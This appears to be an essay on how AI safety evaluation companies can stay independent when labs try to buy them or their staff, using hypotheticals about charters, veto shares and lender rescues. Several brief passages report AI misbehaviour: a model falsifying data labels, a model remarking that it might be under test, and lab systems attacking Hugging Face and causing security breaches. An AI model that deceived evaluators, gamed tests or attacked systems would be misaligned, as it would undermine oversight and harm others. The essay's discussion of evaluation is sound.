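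The sale of Promptfoo raises a harder problem, because companies that use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's will now be using a tool that OpenAI controls. Promptfoo makes an open-source tool for testing AI applications, and more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its products. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* reports that the company had raised $23 million and that investors valued it at $86 million in July 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build the technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that use AI agents (OpenAI, 2026).

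OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project. The open-source license lets anyone keep using and modifying the versions already released, whatever OpenAI does next. It probably protects the public better than a benefit clause would, though it doesn't oblige OpenAI to update the tool as new kinds of attack appear.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) identifies the buyer as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic is also a PBC, so the most likely buyers of a safety company may already have public benefit clauses in their own charters. But their directors have to balance the benefit stated in the buyer's charter, not the one in the acquired company's charter.

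Labs have since pursued other companies. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that Anthropic had bought Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI use sensitive data while hardware protects it. The Information reported in *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

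Goodfire seems to have turned down the largest offer. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times after OpenAI's models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that they considered buying the company. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. That could mean more valuable to the world, to its stockholders or to both.

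A $5 billion price would have been four times Goodfire's valuation in its February round. An investor with a tenth of the company, worth $125 million in February, could have sold that stake for $500 million before the end of the year. If Goodfire's investors accepted the refusal, they either expected to make more later or cared about something besides money.

Few AI safety companies have been acquired so far. SecurityWeek counted 426 security acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Many of those 13 probably had nothing to do with testing advanced models.

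### How they differ from consumer brands

The owner of a consumer brand risks losing customers if it drops the mission they were paying for. An AI safety company has far fewer customers (Gray Swan had just over 20, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta), and some of them might welcome lower standards. Unlike a shopper buying recycled paper towels, a lab preparing to release a model has a commercial interest in a tester that finds less or publishes less.

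Much of the company's value also lies in a few people. During the Goodfire talks, Sam Altman was especially interested in the work of one researcher, Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. An interpretability company that loses three researchers may have little left to sell, whereas Unilever could replace Ben & Jerry's chief executive and keep making the same ice cream.

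The wrong buyer can end an evaluation company's mission even if the charter, staff and budget stay the same. If Anthropic bought a company that tests OpenAI's unreleased models, OpenAI would have good reason to stop sharing those models with a competitor's subsidiary. The company could still test Anthropic's models, but readers would have less reason to believe favorable results.

Many evaluators also need to publish what they find. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its research significantly. The finding led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An Anthropic subsidiary could have done the same analysis, but Anthropic would have decided whether to publish it.

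### Independence without a change of owner

An evaluator can lose some of its independence through an ordinary contract. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. That November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff would work inside the company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce is a nonprofit and takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for further access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's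 safety committee.

Apollo, a PBC, accepted similar terms. Its six evaluators can't publish what they learn from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

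Legal form seems to have made little difference here. The nonprofit and the PBC both needed something only OpenAI could provide, and OpenAI set limits on both.

Contract terms made more difference. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Speaking publicly hasn't yet got Apollo the access it wanted, but it lets readers judge how much the eventual report can show.

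### If a lab buys the company

Suppose a Delaware PBC called Marlstone tests AI models for deception. Its charter states its public benefit as publishing independent tests of advanced AI. It has 10 million voting shares. After three funding rounds, the founders hold 49% of the votes, employees 5.4% and investors 45.6%. One of the labs whose models it tests offers to buy the company for $500 million.

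Under a plain PBC charter, Marlstone's directors can accept the lab's $500 million offer, turn it down, or take $400 million from a buyer like Cisco that doesn't develop the models Marlstone tests. If they recommend the lab's offer, the investors and employees, who together hold 51% of the votes, can approve the merger over the founders' objections. The lab would then own every share and could delete the clause. It would have more reason to do so than most buyers, since a subsidiary that tests its owner's models can hardly call its tests independent.

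A two-thirds rule that covers mergers would let the founders block this one. But they would need to check their investment agreements, which often include a "drag-along" term requiring every stockholder to sell once a stated majority agrees. Even with the rule, the lab could still buy the investors' and employees' shares directly unless other agreements restricted those sales. That would give it 51% of the votes and the power to elect the board.

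A veto share held by a charity could also block the merger, and it would keep the clause in the charter even if the lab bought all the other shares. But the charity couldn't make competing labs trust Marlstone with their unreleased models or make the new owner publish anything.

To keep the work going, Marlstone would have to put part of it beyond the buyer's control before any sale. It could give a nonprofit a permanent license to its tests, with the right to update them, run them and publish the results. That contract would still bind Marlstone under a new owner, and a buyer of the software alone would generally take it subject to the license. The nonprofit would need money, staff and its own agreements with the labs, but it would not have to develop the tests from scratch.

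### If a lab hires the founders

If the lab instead offered jobs to Marlstone's founders and eight of its twelve researchers, and paid $60 million for a non-exclusive license to its tests, Marlstone would keep its charter and its clause, as Inflection did.

A PBC's directors can refuse the license, or grant it and spend the $60 million on a new team instead of paying it out to investors. The charter permits either choice but can't stop the staff from leaving. A two-thirds vote requirement doesn't help unless it covers licenses of the company's main technology. Even then, the founders hold the votes needed to block the license, and they are about to take jobs with the lab.

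A veto share would work better here because the charity isn't leaving. If its veto covers such licenses, the charity can bargain, because the lab wants protection against a lawsuit over what its new employees know. The charity could consent on condition that the lab gives Marlstone's remaining staff access to its models for two more years, or that half the fee goes toward replacing the people who left. If the charity refuses outright, the researchers may leave anyway, and the company will have neither the team nor the money.

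Contracts can make departures slower and more expensive. Employees' shares can vest over four years or more, so people who leave early lose some of them. Marlstone could also ask each lab it tests to accept a waiting period before hiring Marlstone's evaluators. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Founders would need legal advice on a waiting period, because agreements between employers not to recruit each other's staff can break competition law.

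If a nonprofit owned the tests and licensed them to Marlstone, the lab would have to negotiate with the nonprofit for the technology but could still hire the team. None of these protections can make researchers stay, so the most a founder can do is make it easier for other people to continue the work.

### If lenders rescue the company

In the third case, Marlstone loses its largest contract and has six weeks of cash left. Its lenders agree to provide more cash if they can convert $15 million of debt into stock at $1 a share. They receive 15 million new shares, and the votes change as follows.

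| Holder | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 49.0% | 19.6% |
| Employees | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Investors | 45.6% | 18.2% |
| Lenders | 0% | 60.0% |

After MPower, Marlstone's directors could probably approve this safely if they were informed and had no stake in the deal. The lenders could then elect a new board and delete the public benefit clause without anyone else's vote. If deleting the clause required a two-thirds vote, the lenders would need 1,666,667 more votes, which they could get from holders of just over a third of the investors' shares. The founders and employees together would no longer have enough votes to stop them.

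Marlstone's charter could guard against this by authorizing few spare shares. The board couldn't then issue 15 million new ones until stockholders voted to authorize them. A charity's veto could cover any issue of shares that changes control. In an emergency, however, a refusal or long delay under either protection could put the company out of business.

If Marlstone pledged its software and data as security, the lenders may also be able to sell them. If a nonprofit owned the tests, the lenders couldn't sell those, so they would probably lend Marlstone less or charge it more.

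If one of the lenders is a lab, the conversion might give it control of the company that tests it, without the lab having to make an offer. A founder who fears a purchase by a lab should be just as careful about borrowing from one.

### What the protections cost

The table gives likely effects, not measured ones.

| Protection | Money | Hiring | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PBC charter | Small legal fees and a statement every two years | May attract people who share the mission | Little effect |
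| Two-thirds rule | Small legal fees, perhaps a lower share price | Little effect | Can delay a sale or rescue |
| Veto share held by a charity | More legal work and lower offers from investors | Employees' shares may be worth less | Needs outside consent for each listed decision |
| Tests owned by a nonprofit | Payment at fair value, and less security for lenders | Employees' shares may be worth less | Two organizations must agree |
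| Remaining a nonprofit | No venture capital; relies on grants and fees | No shares to offer | Must wait for grants |

Founders bear the main cost of a veto when they raise money. Suppose investors would pay $10 million for 20% of Marlstone, but want 25% if a charity can block a sale. The founders and employees would give up an extra 5% of the company for the veto. If Marlstone later became worth $500 million, that 5% would be worth $25 million.

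Hiring may be the more serious problem, because safety companies and the labs they test compete for the same researchers. An engineer with 0.2% of a company that sells for $5 billion receives about $10 million. If the company has promised never to sell to a lab, the engineer may have to wait for a stock market listing or another buyer, and might never get either. The company could make up part of the difference with higher pay, but it would then have to raise more money, which dilutes the founders further. Some researchers would accept less for a believable promise of independence, but nobody knows how many.

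Taking no money from labs also means giving up revenue. Transluce can do this for its pilot because it has other funding. A company that must earn a return for venture investors would find it hard to do the same if labs make up much of its market.

### Is the charter alone worth having?

The best argument for a plain PBC charter is that it costs little and gives directors discretion. That discretion matters most once a board has decided to sell, because a PBC's directors don't have to take the highest price. It matters less in deciding whether to sell at all, since ordinary directors can usually refuse an offer too. Goodfire, for example, might have been able to reject OpenAI without being a PBC.

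Choosing to be a PBC can also signal something about the founders' intentions to recruits, donors and customers. Grant Canary wanted to make Mast Reforestation, a tree-planting company, a PBC when he founded it ten years ago, but his lawyers talked him out of it. He converted it in 2026 after thinking about how a mission could outlast its founders, according to *Mast Reforestation converts to a Public Benefit Corporation* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026). A founder who returns to the idea after a decade is probably sincere, but a new startup that picks the form on its lawyer's advice may not have thought about it much, and outsiders see the same PBC label on both.

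A company also doesn't seem to need the signal to win the labs' trust. Eleven recent system cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, cite Gray Swan's work, though the company's funding announcement doesn't mention a public benefit clause.

Critics can fairly argue that the charter gives false comfort. A donor might give Apollo's former nonprofit $1 million, or a researcher might turn down a lab's salary, because they believe PBC status will keep the company independent. In each of Marlstone's three cases, the plain charter leaves the outcome to directors and stockholders, who may want something else. Goodfire's 2024 purpose wouldn't have prevented a sale to OpenAI either, because an interpretability team inside OpenAI could also advance humanity's understanding of AI.

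Apollo and Luthien apparently share some of this concern, since both planned further protections when they adopted the benefit corporation form. A company can easily reduce the false comfort by publishing its charter, stating which votes could change it, and not calling the clause a guarantee. A clause that names independence or publication would also give directors a clearer standard than one that names safety in general.

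### When selling to a lab might be better

Some safety companies could do more good inside a lab. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only a finished model arrive too late. It says such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

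Outside evaluators can get little time with a model. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's Astra over three days and found that it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model. But 41–51% of samples included a remark that Astra might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A team within OpenAI could have spent months on the question, with access to the training data and earlier versions of the model.

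A lab can also use a tool on its most advanced models immediately. OpenAI's leaders approached Goodfire when their staff were struggling to explain real security breaches. If Goodfire's methods could have prevented the next breach, a researcher might reasonably have preferred working at OpenAI to staying at a smaller, independent company.

The case for selling the company is strong if it makes a tool and weak if it is an independent evaluator. Software that detects deception works equally well under any owner who uses it and lets others use it. An evaluator's favorable report is valuable to the public largely because the lab didn't write it. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) credits independent assessments with guarding against blind spots. The person who said publicly that three days weren't enough to judge Astra also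 worked outside OpenAI.

Even a company that makes safety tools can get them used inside an AI lab without selling itself. Goodfire's researchers are now working inside OpenAI on monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement still gives OpenAI much of the help it wanted, and Goodfire can offer the same methods to Anthropic and everyone else. An exclusive sale would do more for safety only if the combined company could do things that a contract wouldn't allow.

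### Choosing among the protections

A company that makes safety tools can probably manage with a specific public benefit clause and a two-thirds voting rule. The rule should cover changes to itself and every route around the clause, including licenses of the company's main technology. The company should also release its most important tools under an open-source license if it can still earn enough to operate. The public would then still have those tools if a lab later bought the company, as happened with Promptfoo.

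An evaluator that exists to publish independent results needs stronger protection. The safest choice is to remain a nonprofit, if grants and fees can pay for the work. If they can't, a nonprofit could own the tests and the right to publish, while a PBC sells monitoring software and other products to businesses. Apollo went partway toward this when it decided to separate its product team from its research, but both teams belong to the same company, and the PBC bought the intellectual property.

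Either kind of evaluator should settle publication rights in each contract with a lab, including the right to disclose what the lab refused to show it. It should also avoid depending on one customer. If a single lab provides 60% of Marlstone's revenue, that lab can influence what Marlstone publishes by hesitating over a renewal, and no charter provision would apply to that pressure.

All this is easiest to arrange before the first funding round. Luthien's choice to authorize a guardian and appoint one later is understandable for a tiny company. But by the time a lab offers to buy the company, the founders may need consent for the appointment from investors who would profit from the sale, and the founders may want to accept the offer themselves.
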